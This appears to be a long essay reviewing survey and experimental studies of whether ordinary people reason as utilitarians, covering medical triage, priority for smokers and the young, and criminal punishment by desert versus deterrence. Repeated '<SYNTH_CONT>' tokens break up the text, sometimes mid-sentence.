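Some of the 87% who recommended the utilitarian option did not think it obligatory. Kneer and Hannikainen also asked whether each course of action was permissible. They scored an answer as 1 if only saving the five was permissible, 0 if only doing nothing was, and 0.5 if both or neither were. The average for redirecting the tank was 0.69, so at most 69% of respondents thought it the only permissible choice. Similarly, some people in Sheskin and Baumard's study thought diverting a trolley was acceptable but not required.

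*The Intensive Care Lifeboat* (Arora, Savulescu and colleagues, 2016), a survey about intensive care for newborn babies, found a similar preference for saving larger numbers. When members of the public were asked about a rescuer who could send a lifeboat to five people or to one, the overwhelming majority sent it to the five. Some egalitarian philosophers argue that the rescuer should toss a coin instead, so that everyone has the same chance.

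### Why so many people maximised

Kneer and Hannikainen tested whether the Covid-19 pandemic had made people more utilitarian by comparing answers to traditional moral dilemmas from May 2019 and May 2020. None of the dilemmas was about Covid-19 or intensive care. About 900 people took part, with different people in each year. The share who favoured sacrificing one person to save more was 62% before the pandemic and 63% during it.

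Their other explanation was realism, since people may not take a runaway trolley seriously but in 2020 could easily imagine a hospital running out of oxygen. Kneer and Hannikainen gave 487 people an oxygen case and a matching case about house fires, in which a fire engine could leave a small fire to save more people from a larger one. Counting only the case each person read first, 87% would redirect an oxygen tank, but 65% would redirect a fire engine that was still on its way.

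Realism explains the other results less well. It should also have raised support for disconnecting a patient, but 53% favoured that, while 64% favoured calling a fire engine away from a fire it was already fighting. The difference could be due to chance, though respondents also rated disconnecting the patient as less permissible. Kneer and Hannikainen expected triage to seem more real where the virus was common, but the number of local cases did not affect people's answers. A likely alternative explanation is that people think a patient has a claim to oxygen she is already breathing, but not to a tank that has yet to arrive.

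The structure of the choice probably matters more than its realism. All six patients are in the same danger. Whoever redirects the tank fails to save one of them but does not injure anyone, unlike someone who pushes a bystander in front of a trolley. The hospital also cannot treat all six alike by giving each a little oxygen. Many of Ubel and colleagues' respondents chose to save 100 fewer lives so that everyone could have the same cancer test, but when neither test could reach everyone, most chose the one that saved more lives. In triage someone is always left out, so people who want to include everyone cannot choose that over saving the larger number.

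### Younger and older patients

A utilitarian who can save only one of two patients also considers how long each would live afterwards. If both are equally likely to recover, that usually favours the younger one. People disagree about this much more than about saving five people instead of one. During the pandemic, Roger Severino, then head of civil rights at the US health department, condemned such policies as "ruthless utilitarianism" and said he would investigate those who applied them.

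Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2021), in *Moral responses to the COVID-19 crisis*, studied who supports priority for the young. In May 2020, they recruited 15,420 people in ten Latin American countries through social media, 94% of them in Argentina. Participants rated actions in five situations on a scale from "completely wrong" to "completely right". Three situations set public health against privacy, businesses and gatherings, or loyalty to a friend who had broken quarantine. In the fourth, an ethics committee gave ventilators to patients under 30 before older ones with the same chance of recovery, instead of treating people in order of arrival. The fifth involved breaking rules on animal research to get a vaccine sooner.

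Navajas and colleagues found two patterns in how each person's five answers went together, both stronger than chance would produce. In both, people who put public health first in one situation tended to do so in the other two. In one pattern, which Navajas and colleagues call a concern for human life expectancy, these people also favoured younger patients and faster vaccine research. In the other, which they call equitable public health, people who put public health first opposed priority for the young and wanted to protect the animals. Both patterns appeared again in a representative sample of 1,300 Americans that October.

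Participants also completed the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which measures two weakly correlated attitudes. Instrumental harm is willingness to hurt an innocent person when this helps several others. Impartial beneficence is equal concern for everyone's well-being, including being willing to make large sacrifices for strangers. People who accepted instrumental harm tended towards the life-expectancy pattern (correlation of 0.20 in the United States), while people high in impartial beneficence tended towards the equitable one (0.39).

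This is awkward for utilitarianism, which combines the two attitudes. In Kneer and Hannikainen's studies, people high in impartial beneficence were slightly more likely to favour saving five patients over one, but in Navajas and colleagues' studies, such people tended not to rank patients by age. They may take "counting everyone equally" to mean that each patient has an equal claim to be saved, whereas a utilitarian means that each year of equally good life counts the same, whoever lives it. On the utilitarian view, a patient with 55 years left has more to lose than one with 15. The evidence for this interpretation is indirect, because each pattern combines answers to all five questions.

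### Not knowing which patient you would be

Older people also have a personal reason to oppose priority for the young. Rawls's veil of ignorance was meant to remove such reasons. *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) turned it into an exercise. Participants first imagine that they have an equal chance of being each person in a dilemma and say what they would want for themselves. Then they judge the ordinary version of the dilemma. In one case, summarised by the careers website The Ladders, taking one hospital patient off oxygen would save nine earthquake victims. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the ten has a 90% chance of living if the doctor takes the oxygen away and 10% if not.

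Across seven experiments with 6,261 people, participants who did the exercise made more utilitarian choices afterwards, including in a real decision about which charity should receive a donation. The exercise also makes people think about numbers and other people's positions, so Huang and colleagues tested whether this alone could explain the effect. In a dilemma about a self-driving car that must kill either its passenger or nine pedestrians, some participants imagined a 1 in 10 chance of being the passenger, as impartiality requires, while others imagined a 9 in 10 chance. The first group later gave more utilitarian answers, although both groups had done the same kind of arithmetic.

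Huang, Bernhard and colleagues (2021), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias*, applied the exercise to ventilators. Hospital staff are preparing to connect a 65-year-old to the last ventilator when a 25-year-old arrives. Whichever patient gets it will live to 80. A person with an equal chance of being either patient would gain an average of 7.5 years if the hospital treats people in order of arrival, and 27.5 if it treats the younger patient.

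Without the exercise, 53% of participants thought it acceptable to give the ventilator to the younger patient. With it, 66% did. When the same team repeated the experiment with 1,256 people, the share rose from 53% to 61%. The effect came entirely from people over 30:

| Age of participants | Acceptable, without the exercise | Wanted it for themselves, not knowing who they would be | Acceptable, after the exercise |
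|---|---|---|---|
| 18–30 | 66% | 83% | 62% |
| 31–59 | 47% | 75% | 61% |
| 60 and over | 33% | 62% | 62% |

The change among the oldest participants is large but imprecise, since only 37 of them did the exercise and passed the comprehension checks. Including those who failed the checks, 55% of the over-60s found it acceptable afterwards, compared with 33% without the exercise.

Some participants may have stuck to their first answer, as Ubel's respondents did when Medicaid enrolment doubled, but that cannot be the whole explanation. In the youngest group, 83% wanted the younger patient to get the ventilator, but only 62% then called it acceptable. At least a fifth of that group must therefore have wanted this choice for themselves but judged it wrong for the doctor to make it.

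Self-interest thus seems to explain why older people objected more than younger ones. It does not seem to explain why, after the exercise, just under two in five people in every age group still thought it unacceptable to favour the younger patient. These people would forbid the option that saves more years, which goes further than declining to require it. A few may have had utilitarian reasons, such as fear that doctors with discretion would start to discount disabled patients, or the distress of withdrawing treatment that staff had begun to prepare.

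People who would save the younger patient are not necessarily utilitarians either. A prioritarian who looks at whole lives would also save a 25-year-old over a 65-year-old, because the 25-year-old would otherwise have a much shorter life, and might do so even if both had the same number of years left. To distinguish the two views, researchers would have to vary the patients' ages and remaining years separately.

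Support for prioritising the young may also depend on how much people know about the patients. Ritov and Garcia (2022) argue in *Ventilator allocations*, based on three studies during the pandemic, that the emotions people feel when they know a patient's name can interfere with giving priority to the young, even though the name doesn't affect how many years of life a ventilator saves.

### Livers for patients who are less likely to survive

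Patients can also differ in how likely they are to benefit. Suppose 200 people will die without a new liver, and only 100 livers are available. Half the patients have an 80% chance of surviving after a transplant and half have a 40% chance. If all the livers go to the patients with better prospects, about 80 people survive. If each group gets 50 livers, about 60 do.

In the 1990s, Ubel and the economist George Loewenstein asked members of the public to distribute scarce livers between groups like these. Many would not give every liver to the patients most likely to survive, because they wanted those with worse prospects to have a chance too.

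Declining marginal utility cannot justify the equal split in the example, because each patient needs exactly one liver. A utilitarian could point out that patients with no prospect of a transplant lose hope, which is a real harm. But the equal split leads to 20 more deaths, or 300 lost years of life if each survivor lives another 15 years. To justify that, losing hope would have to be as bad as losing three years of life for each of the 100 patients who would otherwise be excluded. The corresponding figure for cancer screening was about one day per person, so the feelings of those excluded could plausibly justify equal screening but not an equal split of livers.

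People therefore treat the number of patients who can be saved differently from the patients' chances of survival, although a utilitarian sees a difference in either as a difference in expected survivors. When one tank of oxygen can save either five people or one, nearly everyone favours the five. When two groups of the same size compete for livers, a higher survival rate in one group does not seem to give its members a stronger claim.

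### The same health gain for a smoker

A smoker or heavy drinker may rank low on a waiting list for two reasons. She may benefit less from treatment, for instance because she will damage a new liver as she did the old one. Or people may think that she brought the illness on herself and deserves less help. A utilitarian accepts the first reason and rejects the second, unless blaming patients has good effects. Reviews of earlier surveys report widespread support for giving lower priority to patients who are responsible for their illness, but this support could rest on either reason, because both apply in ordinary cases.

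An experiment from the Tinbergen Institute, a Dutch school of economics, separates them. Robson, O'Donnell and Van Ourti (2024), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Welfare Weights for Health*, had 569 people in the UK divide a budget between three imaginary individuals in each of 20 or 30 rounds. Each individual turned resources into healthy years at a different rate, so that

healthy years = resources received × that individual's rate

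Participants knew the rates and could see on the screen how many years each division would produce. At first they knew nothing else about the three.

In an invented example of the choice they faced, the budget for the round is 240, two individuals have a rate of 0.5 and the third has a rate of 1.

| Division | Healthy years for each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Everything to the third | 0, 0 and 240 | 240 |
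| Equal resources | 40, 40 and 80 | 160 |
| Division that fits the average participant | 43, 43 and 69 | about 155 |
| Equal health | 48, 48 and 48 | 144 |

Most participants gave fewer resources to people who made better use of them, but not so few that everyone ended up equally healthy. Robson and colleagues estimate an *α* of 1.45 for health, on the scale economists use for income. That value produces the third division in the table.

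The table exaggerates how much health participants gave up, because nobody lives 240 healthy years. If they assumed a limit of 100, the maximum total in this round would be 170 years, with 100 for the third individual and 70 shared by the others. The average participant's division would still fall short of the maximum, but by 15 years rather than 85.

The labels provide better evidence. In later rounds, some participants saw each individual's income, while others saw the individuals' sex in one set of rounds and how much they smoked in another. Robson and colleagues assigned the labels independently of the rates, so a smoker was as likely as a non-smoker to make good use of resources. Someone who wanted the most health would have ignored the labels. Participants often did not:

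| Label | Gave more health to | No clear preference | Gave more health to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Women: 15% | 80% | Men: 6% |
| Income | The poorest: 30% | 61% | Richer people: 9% |
| Smoking | Non-smokers: 70% | 28% | Smokers: 2% |

Robson and colleagues estimated that the average participant valued a small health gain for a non-smoker about 60% more than the same gain for a smoker. The smoking label by itself roughly doubled the relative value of the non-smoker's gain. Participants' aversion to inequality partly offset this, because smokers in the UK can expect fewer healthy years (about 60, compared with 70 for non-smokers).

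Blame seems to explain much of the effect of the label. Participants rated how far people are responsible for their smoking, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (entirely), and the median answer was 10. Those who gave higher ratings favoured non-smokers more. In Robson and colleagues' model, people who rated responsibility below about 4 would favour smokers, but this part of the estimate is uncertain because few participants gave such low ratings. The median rating of responsibility for income was only 6, which may be one reason far fewer people penalised the poor.

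Robson and colleagues did not change anyone's beliefs about responsibility, so they cannot show that these beliefs caused the choices. Disapproval of smoking may lead people both to hold smokers responsible and to want to give them less. Robson and colleagues cite Ubel and Loewenstein's research on livers as evidence that disapproval affects such decisions regardless of how the behaviour affects health. Participants could also have counted the damage from smoking twice. Smokers often benefit less from treatment, and participants might have overgeneralised this rule too, applying it out of habit even though the rates on the screen already allowed for any difference.

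Bauer and Romann's respondents gave less firewood to a villager whose illness came from smoking. Double counting does not explain this, since they could not have thought that smoking made firewood less useful. They may have given less because they disapproved of the smoking or held the villager responsible for the illness.

A utilitarian could still support lower priority for smokers if it persuaded people to quit. But the threat of lower priority seems unlikely to add much to the fear of lung cancer, and deterrence gives no reason to favour non-smokers among imaginary people whose habits cannot change. Some people who hold smokers responsible do not want to penalise them, perhaps because they feel compassion for anyone who is ill or think that smokers have already paid for their treatment through tobacco taxes.

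Health services have adopted policies that either reason could support. In 2016, health leaders in North Yorkshire announced that smokers and overweight patients would have to wait up to a year for most standard hip and knee operations, according to Warwick Business School's *Why we punish charities that help bad lifestyle choices*. Shaw's *Moral Responsibility Scepticism* reports that a growing number of local NHS bodies in England required such patients to join programmes to quit smoking or lose weight before elective surgery. If these programmes make operations safer or more successful, a utilitarian can approve of them. She would then impose the same wait on patients whose risk was as high and as easy to reduce, even if they had done nothing to cause it. A health service that delayed only the patients it blamed would not be maximising welfare.

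## Sentencing offenders by what they deserve

Many people would give a smoker less health care because they blame her for her illness. They rely on blame even more when they punish crimes. Giving offenders what they deserve and deterring future crimes often require similar sentences, because the most serious wrongs are usually also the ones most worth preventing. In *Why Do We Punish*, Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson (2002) therefore looked for features of a crime that matter for only one of these aims.

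They chose the harm done and the offender's motive to represent desert, and how hard the crime is to detect and how much publicity the sentence will get to represent deterrence. A harsher penalty can make up for a lower risk of capture, and a sentence can deter other people only if they hear about it. When 117 Princeton students sorted these features, between 68% and 76% matched each one with the theory the researchers intended.

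### Two embezzlers and a polluter

In the first study, 336 Princeton students each read about one offender. Some read about James, a clerk who stole $5,600 from a shop to spend on bars and betting. Others read about Ralph, the owner of a chain of dry cleaners, who illegally dumped chemicals he knew would probably reach drinking water. The chemicals doubled the risk of two rare cancers. A third group read about John, who skimmed money from his company's currency conversions, either to help its underpaid factory workers abroad or to pay his gambling debts. The researchers also varied either how easy the crime was to detect or how much publicity the sentence would get.

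Students rated how severe the punishment should be, from 1 (not at all severe) to 7 (extremely severe):

| | Lesser wrong | Graver wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to detect, or little publicity | 4.09 | 5.34 |
| Hard to detect, or wide publicity | 4.17 | 5.46 |

The more serious wrong raised the average by about 1.3 points, from several months in prison to slightly more than a year. The deterrence factors raised it by about 0.1 points, which could easily be due to chance.

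The contrast between James and Ralph is weak evidence for desert, because a utilitarian would also accept more punishment to prevent cancer than to prevent theft from a shop. Carlsmith and colleagues reply that the seriousness of an offence plays no part in a theory like Bentham's, so a society where murder is rare need not punish it heavily. Bentham's rules of proportion suggest that this reading is too narrow.

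John's case is a better test because only the motive for the theft differs. Students rated the punishment he should get at 3.7 if he gave the money away and 4.5 if he gambled, a smaller gap than the 1.4 points between James and Ralph. A utilitarian could still be lenient when he gave it away, because the money did more good for poor workers than it would have done for loan sharks. The students' lack of interest in detection and publicity is therefore stronger evidence that they were not reasoning as utilitarians than their concern with how wrong the act was.

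### Told to think about deterrence

The second study combined the factors to sharpen the contrasts. Its 329 students gave a selfish polluter an average of about a year in prison and a generous embezzler an average of three to four weeks. Detection and publicity again made no difference, although the students had clearly noticed them.

Afterwards, 96 of the students chose a punishment twice more, once according to what the offender deserved and once as a deterrence theorist would. Their punishments averaged 3.8 in severity without instructions, 3.7 when they thought about desert and 4.8 when they thought about deterrence. Carlsmith and colleagues conclude that the students had been following desert from the start.

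But the students did not apply deterrence theory correctly even after reading an explanation of it. They had read that crimes with a low risk of capture need more severe punishment, yet they raised sentences whatever the detection rate. Someone who wants to deter crime but doesn't understand this point will ignore the detection rate when given no instructions, just as someone who wants offenders to get what they deserve would. Ignoring it therefore shows that a person is not reasoning like an expert utilitarian, but not whether her goal is deterrence or desert.

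In the third study, 351 students decided how much effort a company should put into catching an embezzler and into preventing similar crimes. On a scale from 1 (minimal resources) to 7 (maximal), they gave 4.2 to catching the offender and 5.5 to prevention. After learning that the company had caught the embezzler, they based the sentence on the motive and again ignored how hard the crime was to detect. When Carlsmith and colleagues asked directly about desert and deterrence as philosophies, students supported both, desert slightly more (5.4 against 4.7).

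These answers may be consistent. A company can prevent embezzlement with better audits, which harm nobody, so someone can care a great deal about prevention and still refuse to use an offender's sentence for it.

Carlsmith and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people think about deterrence when they consider a type of crime in general and about desert when they judge a particular offender. *Is It All About Retribution* (Twardawski, 2020) provides some support for a similar idea. In its two experiments, with 291 and 366 participants, people's goals in responding to a crime depended on which aspects of it stood out.

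### What people ask before they sentence

Carlsmith (2006), in *The roles of retribution and utility in determining punishment*, looked at which facts people wanted when deciding a punishment. 42 students had to punish a criminal about whom they knew nothing, and could choose five pieces of information (Jarrett, 2006, *An eye for an eye…*). Some concerned retribution, such as the harm done and the offender's intent. Others concerned deterrence, such as publicity, or incapacitation, which means preventing crimes by locking up people likely to commit them. Information about retribution was requested by 97% of students on the first choice, 64% on the second and 57% on the third (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2014, *Are we innate retributivists*). Information about retribution also made students more confident in their sentences.

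In *A Closer Look at an Eye for an Eye*, Keller, Oswald, Stucki and colleagues (2010) repeated the task in three online studies in Western Europe. Their changes to the method strongly affected the overall pattern, but retribution still came first. In *Testing the Intuitive Retributivism Dual Process Model*, Rehren and Zisman (2022) ran a version with 342 British adults, with an average age of 55, and five crimes ranging from blackmail to murder. They gave five points to the type of information a person chose first, four to the second and so on, for a total of 15. Among people given no special instructions, retribution averaged 9.2 points, incapacitation 5.6 and deterrence 0.25.

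Incapacitation is a utilitarian aim, and it received more than a third of the points, so people do care about preventing crime when they sentence, but mainly crime by the same offender. The near absence of deterrence may partly reflect how indirect the questions were. Rehren and Zisman note that seeing why a crime's frequency should affect the sentence takes more steps than seeing why its harm should.

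They also tested a popular explanation that retribution is a quick intuition and people consider consequences only when they stop to think. Asking some participants to think carefully made no detectable difference to what they wanted to know, but this was a weak test because the instruction slowed each choice by only about four seconds.

### Harm matters for deterrence too

A person who asks about harm first may want to know how important it is to deter the crime. In the Princeton sorting task, students had to assign harm to a single theory. Goodwin and Benforado (2014), in *Judging the Goring Ox*, instead had 121 American adults rate how important each feature was for both, from 1 to 5:

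| Feature of the crime | Importance for retribution | Importance for deterrence |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | 4.43 | 4.46 |
| Offender's motive | 3.81 | 3.67 |
| How common the crime is | 3.28 | 3.52 |
| Difficulty of detection | 2.85 | 3.27 |
| Publicity | 2.53 | 2.91 |

People rated harm and motive as the most important features for both purposes. An ordinary person who wanted only to deter crime might therefore choose much the same sentences as the Princeton students did, which seriously weakens the original inference. But a wish to deter crime does not fully explain the students' sentences, because detection and publicity had no measurable effect on them, even though people rated both as at least moderately relevant to deterrence.

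To study a purer case of retribution, Goodwin and Benforado asked people about animals that had attacked. Hardly anyone believes that killing one shark will teach other sharks a lesson; 204 people gave this idea an average rating of 1.46 on a scale from 1 to 9. Yet in experiments where the victims ranged from a German shepherd to a ten-year-old girl, people thought more strongly that an animal deserved to die when its attack had caused a greater loss. They also thought that the animal responsible deserved to die more than an almost identical one of the same species. In further experiments, these judgments were associated with retributive feelings rather than with beliefs about consequences.

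Some people also recommend punishing humans after giving up the utilitarian reasons for it. Rehren and Zisman describe an experiment by Aharoni and Fridlund in which 47 people sentenced an offender whose punishment would achieve little. An interviewer challenged anyone who mentioned a benefit such as deterrence. Most still recommended punishment, though they admitted no such benefit applied and could not give another reason. The experiment was small, and people who cannot explain a view may still have a reason for it.

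### Punishment that the offender never learns of

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* explains that retributivists usually hold at least two beliefs: that it is good in itself for wrongdoers to get the punishment they deserve, and that it is wrong to punish anyone much more than they deserve. A student who refuses to add a year to a sentence just because the crime is hard to detect may hold only the second belief, and might be happy with less punishment if the punishment did no good.

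In *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014) tested the first belief with real money. In their game, two players could each entrust five Swiss francs to a trustee. The researchers multiplied the money, and the trustee returned half, a quarter or none of it to one of the two players. One of the players then received another five francs and could spend any of it to punish the trustee, who lost 20 centimes for every 10 spent. The punishing role was played by 111 men, each in 54 games with different people.

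In half of the games, the trustee would learn by message whether the player had punished him. In the others he would never find out, and he could not work it out from his payment because he did not know how much he had originally received. The trustees had also made their choices in advance, so hidden punishment could not influence their behaviour in the game or teach them anything for later.

Players still punished trustees more for returning nothing than for returning a fair amount. They did so when they were the victims themselves and, less strongly, when the other player was the victim. They punished less when a computer had decided how much to return, so envy or a general dislike of inequality cannot fully explain the result.

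Every 10 centimes spent on punishment left the player and the trustee 30 centimes poorer together. A utilitarian could count the player's satisfaction as a benefit, but it would have to outweigh their combined loss, and his willingness to pay 10 centimes shows only that it was worth at least that much to him. Hidden punishment is therefore better evidence of a departure from maximising welfare than the Princeton sentences, although the stakes were small and the punishers were all young men in Zurich.

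Players punished unfair trustees more when the trustees would find out they had been punished. The players may have wanted to teach the trustees a lesson, or to make them feel bad as well as lose money. *Third-Party Punishment* (2014) reports that groups also punish more when a penalty can deter than when it can only be retributive. People can therefore take deterrence into account when they punish in a simple game, where they can easily see whether the offender will learn anything.

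Few players in Zurich described themselves as retributive. They rated retribution 1.75 out of 5 as a motive, compared with 3.06 for deterrence. Their retribution ratings did not predict how much they spent on hidden punishment. Surveys of people's motives for punishing may therefore underestimate retribution.

### Judges, jurors and other countries

Watamura and Ioku (2022), in *Comparing sentencing judgments of judges and laypeople*, had 50 Japanese judges and 200 members of the public sentence a father who had beaten his six-year-old son to death. Participants divided 100 points between four reasons for punishment: retribution, incapacitation, deterrence and rehabilitation. The public gave retribution 48 points and the judges gave it 35. The judges also chose shorter sentences, averaging 14.7 years compared with the public's 17.3. The difference may come from legal training or from the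 kind of person who becomes a judge.

When the same people rated each reason separately, they considered nearly all of them important, and retribution came only third out of six. People value several aims when they don't have to choose between them. Another Japanese study, *Justification of Sentencing Decisions*, found that retribution was somewhat predominant in serious cases of child neglect. General deterrence came second, unlike in the British results, and the paper links this to a Japanese tendency to emphasise deterrence.

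*Punishment after Life* found support in the United States for consecutive life sentences, even though an offender can serve only part of them. Supporters were less satisfied when a serious offender received just one life sentence. The experiments offered or ruled out parole, so a wish to keep the offender in prison does not easily explain the pattern. Philosophical Disquisitions mentions a comparison of Americans, Canadians and Germans that found minimal differences. Evidence from these wealthy countries is too narrow to show that people everywhere punish in the same way.

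### Do longer sentences deter?

The Princeton students might have ignored detection because they doubted that a longer sentence would prevent anything. They would have had good company. Robinson and Darley (2004), in *Does Criminal Law Deter*, accept that having a system of punishment deters crime, but argue that changing its rules to deter more usually does not. A longer sentence can deter a potential offender only if three things are true:

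1. He knows about it.
2. He can use that knowledge when he decides, which he may not do if he is drunk, angry or surrounded by friends.
3. He thinks the likely cost of the crime is greater than the benefit.

The third condition often fails because so few crimes lead to punishment. According to Robinson and Darley's figures for the United States around 2000, only 1.9% of burglaries led to a prison sentence, and burglars in state prisons served about 24 months. That averages about 14 days in prison per burglary, and making every term 12 months longer would add only about a week. Prisoners also seem to adapt to prison, so the later months may feel less unpleasant than the first.

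Some evidence does suggest that harsher punishment deters crime. Robinson and Darley quote the economist Steven Levitt, who compared violent crime by young people before and after they became old enough for adult courts. It fell by 3.8% in states where the juvenile courts were most lenient compared with the adult ones, but rose by 23.1% where the juvenile courts were relatively harsh. This looks like deterrence, although tougher courts could also reduce crime by locking up more young people. Robinson and Darley think such explanations account for much of the apparent effect of rule changes.

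So it may be reasonable to ignore detection when choosing one person's sentence. But a utilitarian who doubts that longer sentences deter should also hesitate to give the gambling embezzler more time than the generous one, because extra time that prevents no crime only does harm. She could justify the extra time if gamblers are more likely to steal again, but Carlsmith and colleagues report that, in earlier experiments, the risk of reoffending had little effect on sentences except in extreme cases.

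The students do not seem to have had these doubts. When they tried to think like deterrence theorists, they made punishments more severe, which suggests that they expected severity to deter crime. Carlsmith and colleagues also cite research on supporters of the death penalty who said that it deters murder. Evidence that it does not deter murder did not change their support, so deterrence was probably not their main reason.

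### Could desert prevent more crime than deterrence?

Paul Robinson, a law professor who co-wrote the Princeton studies, thinks a utilitarian should want the law to follow ordinary views of desert. People obey the law partly because they regard it as a guide to right and wrong. If it punishes in ways most people find unjust, it loses this moral credibility, and they become less willing to obey it or help enforce it. On this argument, a law designed only to deter could cause more crime than one designed to give offenders what they deserve.

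The relevant standard is the community's shared intuitions about blame, which Robinson, Goodwin and Reisig (2010) call "empirical desert" in *The Disutility of Injustice*. Philosophers' theories of desert may differ from these intuitions, and a law that followed those theories would not necessarily gain the same credibility.

Robinson and colleagues first compared ordinary people's judgments with seven kinds of American law that aim to control crime:

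- long sentences for repeat offenders, such as "three strikes" laws
- severe penalties for drug offences
- trying children as adults
- abolishing or narrowing the insanity defence
- strict liability, which allows conviction without proof of fault
- felony murder, which treats a death caused during another serious crime as murder even if it was an accident
- criminal penalties for breaking regulations

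They found that these laws seriously conflict with people's intuitions by punishing offenders more than people think they deserve. Sentencing offenders by what they deserve could therefore make the system less harsh.

To explain why voters support laws they find unjust, Robinson and colleagues point to public fear, politicians who worry about the next election, and news reports that leave out facts people need to understand a sentence. When voters think of a typical offender, they may also picture the terrible crimes that make headlines. Philosophical Disquisitions describes research by Carlsmith in which people supported zero-tolerance policies but stopped supporting them when they realised the punishments would not be proportionate.

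Robinson and colleagues then tested how injustice affects the law's moral credibility. One experiment used seven cases with sentences likely to cause a lot of disillusionment and seven with sentences likely to cause little. They also analysed a separate dataset on moral credibility. They conclude that injustice makes people less likely to cooperate with the law and comply with it, and so leads to more crime.

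A change in people's attitudes after reading about unjust sentences does not show that they will commit more crimes. To justify replacing deterrence with desert, a utilitarian would need to estimate how many crimes occur because the law has lost credibility and compare them with the crimes that the harsher deterrent rules prevent.

Robinson's argument about credibility is also hard to reconcile with his argument against deterrence. If potential offenders mostly do not know the rules, the injustice of those rules cannot disillusion them. He could answer that people hear about notorious cases without knowing the law behind them. But news of those cases could also deter people, and a fair sentence could look unjust when reporters leave out some of the facts.

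A more basic objection is that people may not share precise views of desert. In *Desert, Democracy, and Sentencing Reform* (2006), Ristroph writes that the exact amount an offender deserves has seemed "something of a metaphysical mystery", and in her later *How (Not) to Think Like a Punisher* she discusses the "elasticity" of desert. In *Juror Sentiment on Just Punishment*, Gwin (2010) reports that twelve jurors at the same trial recommended sentences ranging from 5 to 48 months, so no sentence could have matched all their views.

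Robinson can reply that people agree much more about which crimes are worse, and Carlsmith and colleagues cite several studies showing this. The law could then keep its credibility by ranking offences in the right order. But two systems can rank crimes identically while one imposes sentences twice as long as the other. A government cannot choose between them on ranking alone, so a utilitarian could pick the shorter sentences if they prevented as much crime.

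Even if Robinson is right about compliance, his argument does not show that ordinary people are utilitarians. The law gains credibility from giving offenders what they deserve only because people already care about desert for other reasons. Players in the Zurich game also paid for hidden punishment, which could not have improved anyone's respect for the rules.

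## Penalties for offences that are rarely detected

The Princeton students gave an embezzler much the same sentence whether his crime was easy or hard to detect. A utilitarian who wanted to deter embezzlement would vary the sentence with the chance of detection, and economists have a simple formula for how much.

### Harm divided by the chance of detection

Suppose an offence does harm *H* to other people, and the authorities catch a fraction *p* of the people who commit it. Someone who would gain *g* from the offence, and would pay a penalty *s* if the authorities caught him, can expect to pay *ps* on average. If he cares only about the money, he goes ahead when *g* is greater than *ps*. A utilitarian counts his gain as well as the harm, so she wants him to go ahead only when *g* is greater than *H*. These conditions match when *ps* equals *H*, so the penalty should be:

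*s* = *H* ÷ *p*

If the harm is $100 and the authorities catch one offender in ten, the penalty is $1,000. Someone who would gain $60 from the offence refrains, because he can expect to pay $100. Someone who would gain $150 goes ahead, and a utilitarian accepts this because the offender gains more than other people lose. A penalty of only $100 would deter nobody who stood to gain more than $10.

*The Fairness of Sanctions* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2000) sets out the usual assumptions. Offenders are neutral towards risk, so a 10% chance of losing $1,000 is as bad for them as losing $100 for certain. The penalty is a fine they can afford, which costs society nothing in itself because it only transfers money. Offenders know roughly what the penalty is and how likely they are to escape it. Courts rarely convict innocent people, which matters because a tenfold fine costs each wrongly convicted person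 ten times as much.

### Jurors who knew the odds

American civil courts could apply the formula through punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation. If only one victim in ten obtains compensation, a company that pays that victim ten times the harm they suffered pays for all the harm it does. Compensation covers *H*, so the punitive damages should be *H*/*p* − *H*.

Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (1999), in *Do People Want Optimal Deterrence?*, tested whether jurors would, without prompting, set higher penalties for offences that are less likely to be detected. They asked 699 people in Phoenix, Arizona, who were eligible for jury service, to set punitive damages in three cases. These involved a child who swallowed allergy pills from a bottle with a substandard safety cap, a patient whose surgeon had skipped standard precautions, and a driver whose steering failed. The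 company in each case made about $150 million a year and already had to pay $200,000 in compensation. Participants read that 1 in 100, 1 in 10 or 1 in 5 victims in situations like these eventually obtains compensation, and each participant saw a different rate in each case.

| Victims who obtain compensation | Punitive damages by the formula | Average award |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $19.8 million | $894,000 |
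| 1 in 10 | $1.8 million | $973,000 |
| 1 in 5 | $0.8 million | $1,012,000 |

By the formula, awards in the top row should be about 25 times as large as those in the bottom row. They were actually slightly smaller than those in the bottom row, though the difference could easily be due to chance. The averages are based on the logarithms of the awards, so a few enormous sums do not dominate them.

The experiment encouraged participants to consider the detection rate, since it was the only figure that changed between cases and the instructions said that punitive damages are meant to deter as well as punish. But participants could still have wanted to deter companies without realising that the detection rate matters for deterrence, which is also a problem for the Princeton studies.

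Schkade and colleagues therefore put the idea directly to 84 students at the University of Chicago Law School, who learn the theory of deterrence in their first year. In one question, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has fewer agents per person in Utah than in California and cannot hire more, so an official proposes higher penalties in Utah to make up for the shortfall. In the other, an employer's reckless safety practices have severely injured a construction worker. A jury awards him $50,000 in compensation and $300,000 in punitive damages, but the judge cancels the punitive award because there was essentially no chance that the worker would go uncompensated.

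Both decisions follow the formula, yet 75% of the students disagreed with the tax policy and 84% with the judge. Ignorance of deterrence theory can hardly explain this. Some may have had utilitarian objections. For example, they may have expected people in Utah to resent the policy and cooperate less with the IRS, or thought $50,000 was too little for a severe injury, although the question described it as full compensation. Schkade and colleagues also wonder whether students would have objected less if the IRS had lowered penalties in California, or raised them everywhere after a budget cut.

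### Did people reject the idea or overlook it?

Sunstein (2024) looks back on this research in *The outrage heuristic* and concludes that people are "intuitive retributivists" who punish according to how outrageous they find an act. In related studies, people largely agreed about how outrageous various personal injury cases were, and their outrage closely predicted how severely they wanted to punish. On this account, a low chance of detection should affect punishment only if it makes the act seem worse, perhaps because the offender took care to hide it.

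Baron and the psychologist Ilana Ritov doubt that a commitment to desert is the whole explanation. *The Role of Probability of Detection in Judgments of Punishment* (Baron and Ritov, 2009) reports nine experiments, one a questionnaire for Israeli judges and the rest online. They found almost no sign that people paid attention to detection rates when they presented cases with different rates separately, but a substantial minority took the rates into account when they presented the cases side by side. In one experiment, prompting people to think about deterrent effects also made them pay more attention to the rates.

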